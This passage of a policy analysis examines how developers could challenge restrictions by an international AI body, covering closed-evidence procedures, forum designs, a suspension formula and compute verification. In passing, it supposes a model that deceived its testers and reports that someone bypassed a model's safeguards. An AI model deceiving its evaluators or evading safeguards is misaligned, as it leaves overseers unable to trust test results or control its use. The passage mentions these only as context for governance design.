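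A judge who reads evidence without hearing the company's response is likely to miss technical mistakes. The memo against Anthropic was not secret, and the government eventually filed all its evidence publicly. The memo included the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, which Anthropic's engineers immediately knew was wrong. If the memo had been classified, Judge Lin might have had no reason to doubt that claim.

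In the United Kingdom, a special advocate can represent the interests of a challenger who is excluded from closed hearings. The advocate is a barrister with security clearance who reads the secret evidence, questions government witnesses in those hearings and argues that more of the evidence should be disclosed. Parliament introduced the system for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The advocate can talk freely to the challenger before seeing the secret evidence, but afterwards generally needs the court's permission to communicate about the case.

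This restriction would badly hurt an AI developer, because a special advocate who read that a model had deceived its testers could not ask the developer whether the test had used an old version. Special advocates have also complained for years that they have little practical ability to call their own experts.

British judges have partly filled this gap by requiring the government to disclose the core of its case. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under anti-terrorism control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate useful instructions. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied this rule to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market. But in 2011 the Supreme Court allowed less disclosure in a dispute over an official's security clearance, so a developer could not be sure which standard would apply.

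In the EU, as in the United States, judges read the secret evidence themselves, but they must also take into account that the challenger is not there to answer it. In *ZZ v. Home Secretary* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a man refused entry to Britain had to be told at least the essence of the reasons. The General Court's 2015 rules follow Kadi's second case on summaries and on evidence the challenger could not answer, and also allow judges to rely on undisclosed material only when strictly necessary.

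| | Who tests the secret evidence? | What does the challenger learn? | What can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The judge alone | The unclassified evidence, sometimes with a summary | Only what the government left unclassified |
| United Kingdom | The judge and a special advocate | Often the core of the allegations, but not always | The core allegations; the advocate argues about the rest without its help |
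| European Union | The judges alone | At least the essence of the reasons, usually in a summary | The summary; the judges allow for its silence on the rest |

Suppose an agency suspends a model because a secret test in March found that it could help somebody make a pathogen. An American court might let the agency say only that the model failed a safety test. The developer could describe its safeguards in general but could not explain the result. In Britain, a special advocate could ask whether the testers had switched off the safeguards, but only if the advocate knew enough to think of the question. A European summary might reveal the date and type of task without the dangerous details. The developer could then show that it had changed the model in April, and the judges would have to decide whether the March result still justified the suspension.

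## Does an international AI body need a route of challenge?

A national court can free a developer from a restriction only in its own country, and its judges may see just a summary of the international body's evidence. The body could correct a mistake in every country at once. But a reviewer with the power to overrule the body could also let a dangerous training run go ahead, so some people who want strict limits on AI would rather have no reviewer.

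Supporters and opponents of "a right of appeal" often misunderstand each other because the phrase can mean several things. A developer may want to correct the miscount of one training run, or it may want to raise the limit for everybody. Warnings about judges taking over AI policy apply far more to appeals against the limit than to appeals about a miscount.

A treaty could also let states, but not companies, file complaints. It could either suspend a restriction during a review or keep it in force, and many objections to review are really objections to suspending the restriction.

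### The case for a route

Complaints help an organisation find its mistakes. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) describes an early example from UN sanctions. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent told an EU court that the Security Council had targeted them by mistake. The court refused them urgent relief in 2002, but soon afterwards the UN committee took two of them off its list and set up a general procedure for removal requests. Without the lawsuit, the committee would have had little reason to review their cases.

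An AI regulator may also fail to foresee the effects of its orders. The US measure that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 restricted only foreign nationals' access. It followed a report that somebody had bypassed the models' safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Officials could have learned about the nationality problem by asking the company first. A later review would have helped only if it was very fast. In Anthropic's California case, the judge took 17 days to block the government's measures, which is quick for a court.

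Powerful states could misuse the body too. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September 2026 that no single nation or actor should dominate AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give two nations control of most large training runs. They admit that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but expect less of this risk than if AI development continues as it is.

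In 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after he clashed with the United States over inspections. Kingsbury and colleagues note that an international employment tribunal upheld parts of his complaint the following year. He did not return to the job, but he got an independent ruling. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that lost a training run because of similar political pressure would have no tribunal to hear its complaint.

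Governments can also use an international listing for their own purposes. Biersteker and van den Herik mention Guinea-Bissau, where people could not run for office because they were on a UN sanctions list, although the UN's measures did not require this. An international reviewer could not have stopped this unless it also had power over the state that enforced the listing.

Giving reasons and holding hearings may also make states more willing to enforce decisions. Biersteker and van den Herik argue that legitimacy and effectiveness reinforce each other, because sanctions work only if governments across the world carry them out. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The decline in lawsuits after the Ombudsperson began work doesn't show that governments froze accounts more diligently.

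The risk that courts will block enforcement is better documented, since Kadi won twice partly because the UN offered him no adequate remedy. Foreign investors can also go to arbitration. Governments have signed more than 2,000 investment treaties, many of which let a company claim damages from a state without help from the company's own government. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chip maker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands over a national-security measure. If an AI body ordered a data centre to close, the state that enforced the order could face a similar claim, even though the body had made the decision.

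Some opponents of international AI limits also fear an unaccountable committee. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* predicts that AI insiders would staff the committee, decide subjectively "like Soviet commissars", and approve work that established companies can do and their competitors cannot. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column that supports regulation, also takes the worry about established companies seriously. Written reasons, rules on conflicts of interest and an independent reviewer would address much of this, but not Dossier's other objections that nobody could verify China's compliance and that Americans should govern themselves.

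### Global administrative law and its critics

Kingsbury and colleagues provided a theoretical basis for review. They observed that international bodies increasingly do the work of national agencies, such as setting standards and making decisions about named people, without the controls that national agencies face. They use the term "global administrative law" for the rules and practices that hold such bodies accountable, above all through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. In 2005 they called the field embryonic and doubted that anyone could yet write detailed rules for it.

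They give three justifications for these controls, and each requires more agreement between states than the one before:

- Member states need to know that the body's staff are following its rules.
- People and companies have rights, whichever authority interferes with them.
- People should have some democratic control over those who govern them.

An AI treaty between the United States and China would have trouble relying on the last two. Kingsbury and colleagues describe arms control as a field in which states traditionally agree on little beyond the bargain itself and enforce it themselves. They write that a law based on individual rights largely lacks a social basis in such an order.

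The United States and China would both want to know whether the technical body's staff had exceeded their powers, and a company whose chip shipment was blocked would have reason to tell them. The World Bank's Inspection Panel works partly in this way. People affected by a project complain to the panel, and the Bank's board learns whether its managers followed the Bank's policies. The panel can only report and recommend, so the complainants depend on the board to act. A similar panel would help a developer challenge officials who exceeded their powers, but not a restriction that both governments wanted.

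The theory also allows exceptions. National law often sets lower standards for security agencies, and Kingsbury and colleagues say only that lawyers should consider carefully how far to copy this internationally.

Several critics doubt that global administrative law is fair. Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, argues that administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests and could harm developing economies. She also objects to courts taking over political questions, and prefers diversity to one universal set of principles. Xavier, in *Top Heavy*, disputes the claim that administrative law principles make global institutions legitimate and so benefit the Global South.

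*Co-option and Resistance* (Chimni, 2005) raises the most important objection for AI, which is that better procedure may only legitimise unjust laws and institutions if the underlying rules stay the same. Drawing on India's experience, Chimni adds that poor and marginal people often have legal remedies only in theory. He also finds that developing countries need money and technical help before a seat on the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, is much use to them.

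Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would still control the limits even if the refused Brazilian company got a hearing. The hearing might even make their control look fairer than it was. The largest American and Chinese developers would probably use the procedure most, because they could afford the lawyers and experts. Still, the Brazilian company would be worse off without a hearing, since its government has no seat on the Council. Chimni himself thinks administrative law can help weaker parties under conditions such as access to information and support from campaigning organisations.

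General rules need a different kind of legitimacy because they affect far more people than could appear at a hearing. American statutes guarantee the public a role in making many regulations, but *Response to Richard Stewart, "Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance"* (2014) points out that the question is more complex internationally. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, that would represent humanity's diversity. Such an assembly could debate how much risk to accept, but it would be poorly suited to determining whether a training run used 9 × 10^23 operations or 1.1 × 10^24.

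### The case against

A mistaken refusal costs money and delays useful products, but a mistaken permission might be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues recommend low training limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limits too high could do enormous harm. They say even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who agrees has good reason to distrust any procedure that can turn a refusal into a permission.

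Review could also correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. Suppose an AI body wrongly refuses ten training runs and wrongly approves ten others. Only the refused developers would appeal. Even an excellent reviewer would fix some of the refusals and none of the approvals, and a weaker one would also allow a few runs that the body had rightly stopped. The treaty could reduce this bias by letting people contest the approval of models they fear, as stakeholders can under the Paris Agreement's carbon-credit rules, but few proposals for AI appeals have considered this.

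International law may also support caution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. Lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires. If this argument is correct, it is a strong reason not to suspend a restriction, because suspension postpones the preventive measure. It is a much weaker reason not to review a restriction while it stays in force. The argument could also help people challenge an approval, since the duty exists to protect them.

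A rich developer might litigate just to gain time. Turner reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure, so a company of that size could easily afford the legal fees. But a lawsuit gains time only if it puts the restriction on hold. Firms that appeal to the World Bank's Sanctions Board usually remain suspended during the appeal, so they gain little from delay. A developer could still overwhelm a small reviewing staff with repeated complaints and thousands of pages of technical evidence. Other companies would then wait longer for their own reviews, which might benefit the developer if they were its competitors.

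Hearings can expose secrets. If inspectors explained how they found a hidden cluster, other owners would know how to hide theirs better, and a detailed account of a failed safety test might teach somebody a dangerous method. The UN Ombudsperson has reviewed intelligence on terrorism, which is encouraging, but a file on a person's past contacts is usually less useful to an outsider than a working method for removing a model's safeguards. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information even without hearings.

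States might also refuse to join a body whose bargains a tribunal could undo. The vetoes in the MIRI draft, for example, would be worth less to the United States and China if judges could overturn the results. There is some precedent for this concern. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which it accused of exceeding its powers, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. States have accepted binding review of bank contracts, police files and seabed mining, but they kept the final decision over the UN's sanctions lists.

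For now, the design of an appeal would probably not change the American position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. That February he had rejected "bureaucracies and centralised control", AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He would presumably see a tribunal above the regulator as more bureaucracy.

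The last objection is that companies don't need their own right of challenge because their governments can speak for them. This works tolerably for chemical and nuclear inspections, but badly when the company's own government voted for the restriction or wants to drop the complaint in exchange for something else. The investment treaties also show that states are sometimes willing to let companies bring claims themselves. Kingsbury and colleagues warn that these treaties give investors a very powerful tool, probably without enough representation for the public, so an AI treaty that copied them could easily give companies too much power.

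### Should a restriction wait for the review?

A simple calculation shows why suspending a restriction and reviewing it quickly are separate choices. Suspension pays only if

p × C × T > (1 − p) × H

Here p is the chance that the restriction is mistaken, C is its monthly cost, and T is the length of the review in months. H is the expected harm from suspending a justified restriction. The left side is the expected saving if the restriction is mistaken, and the right side is the expected harm if it is justified.

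Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a training run costs $50 million a month, the review takes six months, and there is a 30 percent chance that the refusal was wrong. The expected saving from suspending the refusal is 0.3 × $50 million × 6, or $90 million. Dividing by 0.7 gives a break-even value of about $129 million for the expected harm, H. If H is higher, the refusal should stay in force.

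Different guesses change the break-even point a great deal. This table keeps the invented cost of $50 million a month.

| Chance that the restriction is mistaken | One-month review | Six-month review | Twelve-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | $33 million | $67 million |
| 30% | $21 million | $129 million | $257 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $300 million | $600 million |

These amounts are small compared with the disasters that the treaty drafts are meant to prevent. If a run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, H is $1 billion, and suspending the restriction for six months would be worthwhile only if the restriction were at least 77 percent likely to be mistaken. A much higher monthly cost would raise the break-even H. About $452 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall before 2031, or roughly $9 billion a month if spread evenly. If a restriction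 wasted all of that, the break-even H for a six-month review would be about $23 billion, but in practice the company could use most of the machines for something else.

If the restriction stays in force during the review, the expected cost of waiting for a ruling is p × C × T, which is $90 million for a six-month review and $15 million for a one-month review. The faster review saves $75 million regardless of the size of H. A large H is therefore a strong reason to keep the restriction in place during the review, but it does not justify making the developer wait six months for a ruling.

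This holds only if the fast review is as accurate as the slow one. Suppose permanently lifting a justified restriction would cause an expected $10 billion in harm. The $75 million saving would disappear if rushing made the reviewer just over one percentage point more likely to make that mistake. When the stakes are that high, it would make sense to shorten deadlines and pay for more experts at the same time.

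The formula also leaves out several things:

- The chance of a mistake depends on the rules. If filing an appeal automatically lifted the restriction, developers with hopeless cases would file too, and p would fall.
- The harm depends on the length of the review. If a run takes ten weeks and the review takes four, inspectors could still stop the run before the model is finished. A six-month review would come too late.
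- Costs may not rise evenly. A developer might lose little in the first month and its whole market in the fifth.
- Different people bear the losses. The body could later compensate a company for a wrongful delay, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale that Scher and colleagues fear.

The formula is least useful when H includes human extinction, because any large value of H almost always favors keeping the restriction, even if the restriction is very probably mistaken. An AI body could then defend any decision by claiming that the danger was enormous. Someone outside the body would have to check whether that claim was reasonable, so a very large H makes independent review more important in at least this respect.

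Nobody knows the real value of p either. The World Bank's officer, reconsidering his or her own notices, withdrew about 2 percent of those that firms contested. INTERPOL's Commission, a separate reviewer, found that about 60 percent of the data in deletion cases broke the rules. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is still a reason to treat an AI body's own estimate of its error rate with some suspicion.

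### Where the two sides really disagree

Many people on both sides could accept a quick review of a disputed fact while the restriction stays in force. They would still disagree about whether a reviewer should ever overrule the body's judgement that a model would be dangerous. The answer depends on whether the reviewer would judge better than the body, which researchers could test before any treaty exists. They could give two separate panels the information available before some older models were trained. One panel would judge whether each model would be dangerous, the other would review those judgements, and the researchers would compare both panels' conclusions with what the models turned out to do. If the reviewing panel did no better than the first, there would be little reason to let it decide cases afresh, although it could still catch miscounts and missing reasons.

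The sides also disagree about how far inspectors could undo a mistaken permission. If inspectors can prevent a half-trained model from being copied, briefly suspending a restriction is much less dangerous. Exercises in which hired attackers try to steal such a model would provide some evidence of whether inspectors can do this. Repeated thefts would support those who oppose any suspension.

It is easier to find out whether governments would speak for their companies. An AI body could record each company's requests to its government for help and whether the government took up the complaint. If governments regularly dropped strong cases for diplomatic reasons, a rule that only states may complain would be hard to defend. If they took up nearly all strong cases, a separate right for companies would add costs and bring little benefit.

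It is hard to predict which states would refuse to join. The United States and China might stay out if a tribunal could overrule them, and a treaty without them would not cover most leading AI developers. But the European Union backed the September call to explore a new institution, and its courts have struck down measures implementing UN listings in the Kadi and Aisha Qadhafi cases. EU governments might therefore struggle to enforce the decisions of a body that offered no remedy. The best evidence would be draft texts from negotiations, which governments have not yet begun.

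## What designs are available, and what does each give up?

Negotiators who wanted to give companies a remedy could choose one of six kinds of forum or combine several. Powerful states would most readily accept the forums that bind them least, so stronger protection for companies usually makes the United States and China less likely to agree.

### Six forums

In the simplest design, only governments may complain. This design would work better than Article XI of the MIRI draft if a government could complain about the technical body itself, and if a Council member could not vote on its own inspector's refusal. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, proposes an Adjudicator that would settle disputes between states and recommend remedies or penalties to a political council. The council would decide whether to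 follow the recommendations. The Adjudicator would also decide cases in places without adequate laws, for example on liability, but the paper does not specify who could bring them.

A treaty could instead rely on national courts and set minimum standards for them. Every member state would have to notify a restricted company, give it reasons and let it challenge the national measure before a judge. The judge could cancel that measure, but not the international decision behind it. EU law handles a similar problem by requiring national courts that doubt an EU measure's validity to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can declare the measure invalid. National judges could refer an AI body's decisions to an international reviewer in the same way, but references in the EU usually take more than a year.

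Reconsideration inside the body would be much faster. Staff who did not take the decision could begin the same day, because they would already have security clearance and access to the file. They could easily correct a miscount or a mistaken identity. But they would work for the same Director-General as the colleagues they were checking, and might hesitate to overrule them in a close case. The World Bank's officer rarely withdraws a notice after reconsidering it. Staff checking a colleague's decision would probably do better than an officer reconsidering their own, though nobody knows by how much.

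An ombudsperson could take complaints directly from companies and recommend lifting a restriction. With reverse consensus, the recommendation would take effect unless every council member rejected it. This rule protects companies much less when the council is small. The UN's al-Qaida committee has fifteen members, but the council in the MIRI draft would start with two. If each member independently had an even chance of rejecting a recommendation, a council of two would reject one in four and a council of fifteen about one in 33,000. Real votes are not independent, but two governments can agree far more easily than fifteen. An ombudsperson could help the Brazilian company if only China objected to its run, but not if the United States objected too.

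A panel of lawyers and engineers could issue rulings that bind the body on questions listed in the treaty, such as whether a count was right. States would nominate experts to a roster, and a lottery would pick three for each case, excluding nationals of the states involved. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* suggests learning from the US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency that Congress created in 1970 to decide disputes between the labor secretary and employers. Neutral AI engineers would be hard to find, because many people who know how to train large models work for a competitor of the company that appeals, or own shares in one.

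A standing tribunal would have permanent judges, published judgments and perhaps an appeal stage. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, has a draft statute for investment disputes that includes a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. An AI treaty could use the same structure. Judges with long terms have little reason to please a particular government, and companies would gradually learn from their rulings what words such as "worrisome" mean. But the tribunal would be slow, and expensive if it heard few cases.

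No AI forum exists, so the speeds and ratings in this table are estimates.

| Forum | Who can use it? | Independence | Does the result bind the body? | Speed | Protection of secrets | Would major powers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State complaints | Governments | Low if members judge themselves | Only if the council agrees | Weeks or longer | Good | Very likely |
| National courts | Companies restricted in that country | Varies by country | No | Months to years | Varies by country | Likely, since each keeps its own courts |
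| Internal reconsideration | Companies | Low | Yes, unless the council vetoes it | Days | Very good | Very likely |
| Ombudsperson | Companies | Fairly high | Yes, unless all council members object | Weeks to months | Good, if states share files | Possibly |
| Binding panel | Companies | High | Yes, on listed questions | Days to weeks | Fair, since more people see the files | Unlikely, except for questions of fact |
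| Standing tribunal | Companies and states | Very high | Yes | Months to years | Fair | Very unlikely |

A treaty could send different questions to different forums, such as a binding panel to decide counts and an ombudsperson to review predictions of danger. The United States and China would still jointly decide what is too dangerous, and would give up only the power to insist on a wrong count.

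### Improving a weak forum

If negotiators can agree only on a weak forum, its staff and the member states can still improve the way it works. Biersteker and van den Herik want a decision on every petition to the UN's new Focal Point, and make several other proposals:

- The Secretary-General should appoint someone of high standing with a strong legal background, possibly a former judge, and guarantee the office's independence, money and staff.
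- The Focal Point should routinely present its reports to the sanctions committee in person.
- Petitioners should be able to use the Ombudsperson's list of lawyers who work for free.
- The Focal Point and the Ombudsperson should brief the Council together, so that their procedures become more alike.
- The Council should regularly reassess every listing.

They also want legal help for people whose listing still causes them trouble after it is removed, and clearer rules on who may file a petition for a company. An AI body could adopt most of these ideas through its internal rules. Under the MIRI draft, a duty to decide every complaint would help companies most, because the Council has no deadline.

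Periodic review matters even if the treaty creates a strong forum. In Biersteker and van den Herik's comparison, neither the UN delisting mechanisms nor judicial review includes it. A court normally acts only when somebody sues, so an outdated restriction could last for years if it applies to a small company that cannot afford a lawyer.

### Settings that any forum needs

The treaty first has to define who has standing. The developer named in a decision would have it, and the treaty could let the owner of the data centre join the developer's case but not start a separate one, so that the panel does not hear the same dispute several times. The treaty could also let recognised organisations contest an approval on behalf of people who fear the model.

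Reviewers could apply different standards to different parts of a case. They could decide for themselves whether an inspector's count is right, since they can measure as well as the inspector can, but check a prediction of danger only for sound reasoning. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say restrictions should be proportionate to risk, and that regulators should use the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree. To win under this approach, a developer would have to show that the body's risk estimate was unreasonable or that a milder restriction would have been enough, not just that its own estimate was reasonable.

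The burden of proof could depend on the measure. An applicant has the code and data for its planned run, so it seems fair to require the applicant to show that the run meets the published conditions. For a listing or a pause, the body should have to support its own finding. Under the MIRI draft, unauthorised training beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. That presumption could remain if developers could rebut it, for instance by proving that they had miscounted.

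Any deadline for deciding appeals needs a rule for what happens when the panel misses it. If a missed deadline meant approval, an overworked panel could let a dangerous training run start. If it meant refusal, a hostile government could defeat appeals by delaying them. It might be better to transfer a late case to a reserve panel and pay the developer a fixed daily sum until that panel decides.

On balance, most training restrictions should stay in force during the review, but irreversible penalties should be suspended until it ends. The treaty should list the measures in each group. Otherwise the parties will spend the first weeks arguing about suspension. The treaty could also allow partial suspension of a restriction, letting a developer prepare data and test its code but not begin the main training run.

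Closed evidence may be somewhat easier to handle than in sanctions cases, because much of it will concern the developer's own model. Officials could often show the developer's engineers the full test record in a secure room, which they could hardly do with an informant's report. Foreign intelligence would be harder to share. Scher and colleagues suggest that the AI body might adapt the "third party rule" from intelligence-sharing agreements, which forbids passing on information without the supplying agency's permission. They point out that this rule may keep information even from oversight bodies. A treaty with an appeal panel would therefore need an exception for the panel, or a rule that the AI body cannot rely on evidence the panel has not read.

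When reviewers find a mistake, they need a suitable remedy:

- They could lift the measure if correcting the mistake leaves only one possible answer, as with a miscount.
- They could order a new decision if the body gave no reasons or tested an old version of the model. Different officials should make the new decision by a fixed date, or the body may simply repeat its refusal.
- They could award compensation if the refusal was wrong but the run has since come to look dangerous.

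Under the MIRI draft, the Council's members fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would initially pay any compensation that came from it. That would give them a reason to choose careful inspectors, but also to oppose compensation altogether. A cap on awards might persuade them to accept it.

### Urgent measures

Some orders have to take effect before anyone can hold a hearing. The treaty can let them do so if they also expire automatically and a panel reviews them early. For an order to pause a training run, the steps might be:

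1. The Director-General orders the pause and gives the developer brief reasons within 24 hours.
2. Within three days, a panel hears both sides and lifts the pause if it has no credible basis.
3. The pause ends after 14 days unless the panel confirms it at a fuller hearing.
4. The body may order another pause on the same facts only with the panel's permission.

If restrictions expire automatically, the body has to act to keep one in place, so the developer does not have to keep pressing for a decision. But a dangerous run could restart because somebody missed a deadline. To prevent this, the rules could let the panel extend a pause for a few days without deciding the case, and require the developer to give 48 hours' notice before restarting.

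Who confirms the pause matters just as much. If a pause lapsed unless the Council approved it, as emergency rule changes do in the MIRI draft, the United States or China could free one of its own companies from a pause by withholding approval. An independent panel would have less reason to favour that company.

### Challenges to general rules

The treaty should provide a separate procedure for general rules, such as a FLOP threshold, because these should not be changed in a hearing for one developer.

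Before changing a threshold, the body could publish its proposal, accept comments for, say, 45 days, and then publish the final rule with reasons that answer the main objections. Developers might use those 45 days to start large runs under the old limit, so the notice could apply a stricter limit to any run that began after its publication. Emergency changes would take effect first and go through comment before becoming permanent. Governments outside the Council would also need a say. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives them one by having a conference of all the parties adopt and revise its annexes on the Council's recommendation.

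Published reasons are especially useful for FLOP thresholds, because computation is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a finished model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. They call their own numbers guesses. Article XIII of their draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need revision. If the body published its reasoning for a threshold, companies could compare it with the test results, or at least a summary of them.

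Thresholds also need reassessment on a fixed schedule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act allows this threshold to be updated but has no formula for updating it automatically, even though the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months.

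Reassessment would not always help developers, because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The MIRI draft also sets three years between review conferences, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter.

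Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a limit. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The paper compares several possible conditions:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify. But developers who expect the limit to end could prepare for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to press for or against renewal.
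- A council of experts could decide whether AI had become safe enough. Governments might weigh the risks differently, for example by caring more about unemployment, and see the council as a threat to their sovereignty.
- Experts could answer narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a particular safety problem.

Narrow questions would also make challenges easier, because a company could submit a proof or a test result. But Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose. For a scenario involving NATO members and China, the paper recommends setting a fixed period and creating a new organisation at the start. After the period ends, the organisation would specify when development could safely proceed.

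Between scheduled reviews, anyone could have the right to petition for a change to the threshold. American law already lets people ask federal agencies to issue, amend or repeal a rule. An AI body could be required to reply within 90 days and allowed to answer similar petitions together. A reviewer could check whether the reply dealt with the petition's main evidence and order a better reply if it did not, but could not change the threshold.

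### How a panel could check the facts

A panel could estimate the size of a training run in two ways. One uses the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. The other uses the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The factor of six is a common approximation for the number of calculations per parameter per token.

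In a hypothetical case, an inspector finds 1,000 H100s that have been training one model for 20 days, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. The inspector assumes 60 percent utilisation and gets 1.03 × 10^24 operations, just above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The developer's logs show 40 percent, which gives 6.8 × 10^23. The panel then checks the model, which has 10 billion parameters, and the data records, which show 11.4 trillion tokens. The second formula also gives 6.8 × 10^23, so the developer is probably right unless it falsified both sets of records.

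The parties might still disagree about what counts. Developers often repeat some calculations to save memory. This can add about a third to the operation count, which would raise this total to 9.1 × 10^23. The MIRI draft appears to include such repeats, since it counts the operations done. H100s also perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on the wrong number format could be off by a factor of two.

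Both formulas depend on trustworthy records. Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms, of which these would be most useful in a dispute over a count:

| Evidence | What could it show? | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip types and hours of use | Yes | Each provider sees only its own customers, and a company's own machines are missing |
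| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips were training AI, with 95 percent accuracy in published tests | Yes, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Power meters | The rough scale of the computing | Yes | They cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Secure counters on the chip | The number of operations | No; development would take 18 months to four years, and wide use another four | No working prototype exists |

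H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging, and an owner might be able to tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaty verification are also the least mature. Verification is somewhat easier in a dispute the developer has started than in general monitoring, because the developer wants to prove its case and will hand over records, but the panel still has to check that they are genuine.

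One way to do this is partial re-running, which Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as a check that a developer followed its declared process. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the copy saved at the end. If 10 of 100 intervals were false, and every false interval failed the comparison, re-running 5 would expose the fraud 42 percent of the time. Re-running 20 would expose it about 90 percent of the time but need a fifth of the original computation. Small rounding differences can build up between runs, so the panel would need an agreed tolerance. Re-running also cannot reveal a second, undeclared run on other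 chips.

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors might also need to review the code. They discuss these checks for a system in which developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that their AI is safe enough, and an international body approves or rejects it. They think the approach would probably work if researchers developed the right technologies. It could also help with appeals, because the body could identify which step of the argument failed and the panel could focus on it.

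A refused run never took place and has no logs, so the panel would have to check a plan. For the Brazilian company's run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the panel could ask for a test of 1 percent of the training, then multiply the measured operations by 100. The test would use 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. It would take about an hour and a half on 1,000 H100s at full speed.

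To test whether the disputed method is a trivial variant of the listed one, engineers could train two small models on the same data, one with each method. If the model trained with the disputed method learned much faster, the inspector had good reason to refuse. If the results were nearly identical, the company's claim would be stronger, though methods that perform alike in small models sometimes differ in large ones. The panel would also need its lawyer to interpret the list.

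### The refused run in three forums

This timetable is illustrative. Only the 36 hours and five days that China has to answer Brazil come from the MIRI draft. The rest assumes cooperative officials and experts who are ready to start. The refusal stays in force throughout, and in the last two columns the reviewer agrees with the company.

| Day | State complaint | Ombudsperson with reverse consensus | Binding panel |
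|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Chinese inspector refuses the run | The Chinese inspector refuses the run | The Chinese inspector refuses the run |
| 1 | The company asks Brazil for help | The company petitions the ombudsperson | The company appeals |
| 2 | Brazilian officials study the request | The ombudsperson asks the inspector for reasons | A lottery selects a lawyer and two engineers |
| 3 | The officials consult other ministries | The company supplies its code | The panel examines the code at the data centre |
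| 4 | The officials consult other ministries | An outside expert studies the code | The engineers train two small models |
| 5 | Brazil notifies China | The expert continues | The engineers compare the results |
| 6 | Brazil waits | The expert continues | The panel hears the company and the inspector |
| 7 | China has acknowledged the complaint | The expert continues | The panel writes its decision |
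| 8 | Brazil waits | The expert continues | The panel approves the method, and its ruling replaces the missing signature |
| 9 | Brazil waits | The expert continues | Training starts |
| 10 | China says its inspector acted lawfully | The expert reports | Training continues |
| 12 | Brazil goes to the Council | The ombudsperson interviews both sides | Training continues |
| 15 | The Council collects documents | The ombudsperson recommends approval, and the Council has ten days to reject it | Training ends |
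| 25 | The Council holds a technical session | The Council has not rejected the recommendation, so it takes effect | |
| 26 | The Council continues its discussions | Training starts | |
| 32 | The Council continues its discussions | Training ends | |
| 40 | China withholds its consent, and the refusal stands | | |

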